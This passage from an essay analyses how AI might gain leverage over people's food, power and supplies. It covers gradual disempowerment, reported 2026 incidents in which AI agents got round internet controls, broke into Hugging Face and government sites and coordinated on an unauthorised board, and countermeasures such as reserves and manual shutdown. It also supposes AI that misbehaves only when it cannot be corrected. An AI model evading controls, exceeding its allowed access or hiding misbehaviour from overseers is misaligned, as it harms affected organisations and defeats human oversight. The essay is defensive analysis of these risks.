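His account also suggests that an AI might never make the first small threat. When developers catch a system misbehaving, they train it not to do so again. The system may learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. In the second case, it would avoid causing a limited blackout, because that would expose it while people could still respond. But without a demonstration, people might not believe its threat. An alliance of AIs strong enough to ignore this problem might also have enough robots to need very little from people.

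### Losing influence without a threat

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to the same dependence, in which no AI has to plan anything. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumers buy about 70 per cent of that output. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose wages and then spending power, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers.

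Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions over to machines. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, they cannot meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that serve customers with little money. Nobody would have ordered a cut-off, so people without food or power would have no controller to surrender to.

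Governments could prevent hunger by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over people it no longer depended on. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need their taxpayers less and so have less reason to listen to them. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any.

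There are good reasons to doubt that dependence must go this far. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over work does not disempower people while they keep the right to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Dependence on today's chatbots still looks shallow. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex failed worldwide in July 2026, but the outage caused none of the kinds of harm tracked by an incident monitor hosted by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, according to the monitor's entry, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026). The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. A failure of the software that dispatches power stations would be far more serious, so the answer depends on which system stops.

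Gradual dependence on AI avoids most of the obstacles to open coercion. It needs no believable threat or promise, nobody has to check compliance, and people have no single moment at which to resist. It could also make coercion easier later, because a population that had lost its wages and practical skills would have less to withhold from whoever controlled its supplies. A misaligned AI might therefore gain more by being useful for years than by threatening anyone, though its developers might replace it first.

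### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, roughly 700 agents took part and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they had no permission to use.

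It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also gained access to data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it not public. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had been researching medical spending, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted data or seen patients' records. In India, agents read confidential business records, and none of the affected organisations noticed until the AI companies reported it, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

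No published account of these incidents describes an agent withholding food, fuel, power, water or medicine, or demanding anything in return for them. The closest is one category of case in OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, in which its agents may have "impaired online services". OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had not affected the availability of services. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an agent that tried to obtain the AI company Perplexity's cloud credentials, and related attacks that obtained credentials at two other companies. Such credentials can give an intruder access to data and computing power, but not control of food supplies.

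The agents were apparently trying to complete tasks that people had set them. According to OpenAI, a model in one test broke into a real website because the site happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it, and called the test security "extremely lax". Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI, saw negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. One of the independent investigators was more alarmed and called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

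What happened fits both readings. The agents did not need a long-term plan to cause harm their makers had not intended, and hundreds of them cooperated, whereas in Christiano's hopeful case some would have opposed or reported the others. But they ran on a few related models in the same tests, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how AIs from rival companies would behave. The delays in discovering the intrusions are more worrying. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

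Breaking into a supply system is also much easier than running one. An intruder who can cause a blackout cannot necessarily end it on request, or spare the households that obey. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports new research on breaking in. People can also cause blackouts without AI. Human saboteurs attacked Germany's power grid, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (Machine, 2026).

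### What would weaken the leverage

Backup supplies would weaken an AI's hold by reducing the harm it could do by cutting people off. They would also make it less harmful for people to shut off the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to shut down infrastructure if they know the population can get through the shutdown, and that an AI considering a takeover would then be less sure of success. Nobody has tested this argument, but backups would also help in a storm or a war.

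**Reserves** give people time. Finland's grain store would last about nine months, and Ukraine got through the 2009 gas cut on stored gas. Basic food is cheap to stockpile. Three months of grain at 600 grams a day is 54 kilograms per person, or about 3.7 million tonnes for a country of Britain's size. At roughly $250 a tonne, that would cost about $0.9 billion, plus the expense of storing the grain, replacing it as it ages and milling it without the usual power supply. Electricity is much harder to store for months, and many medicines expire. Without outside help, reserves only postpone the problem, so people would have to use the time to regain control.

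Having **several suppliers** lets people switch when one fails or cuts them off. After Russia reduced its gas deliveries, the European Union bought more from elsewhere, and many American pharmacies moved to other claims processors when Change Healthcare failed. But people must either pay for spare capacity that stands idle in normal times or face high prices in an emergency, as Taiwan did for fuel in 2026. Having several suppliers also helps less if they all use the same software. In 2024 one faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Electricity companies that relied on the same AI model could likewise fail together.

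**Practised manual operation** has some of the clearest evidence behind it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. Keeping that ability means paying for training and extra workers that a company rarely needs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cut such spending. Manual work is also slower and can leave shops short, as it did at Morrisons in 2024.

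**Limits on AI authority** are the least tested of the four measures. Gruetzemacher proposes fitting energy infrastructure with shutdown controls that only people can physically operate, and autonomous machines with hardware that prevents them from acting without cryptographic authorisation. Requiring a person to approve each decision offers less protection than it seems to. In Telangana, officials could overrule the software that cancelled ration cards but often sided with it.

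Oversight also costs money. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its agents' past activity for misalignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is over $180 million a year, and AI models were doing much of the reviewing. People also can't approve every decision, because a grid close to collapse has to disconnect customers faster than anyone could decide. Requiring human approval is most practical where a delay does little harm, as when an official visits a family before cancelling its ration card or a utility checks who lives in a home before disconnecting it. An AI would have to control those same decisions to reward obedience one household at a time.
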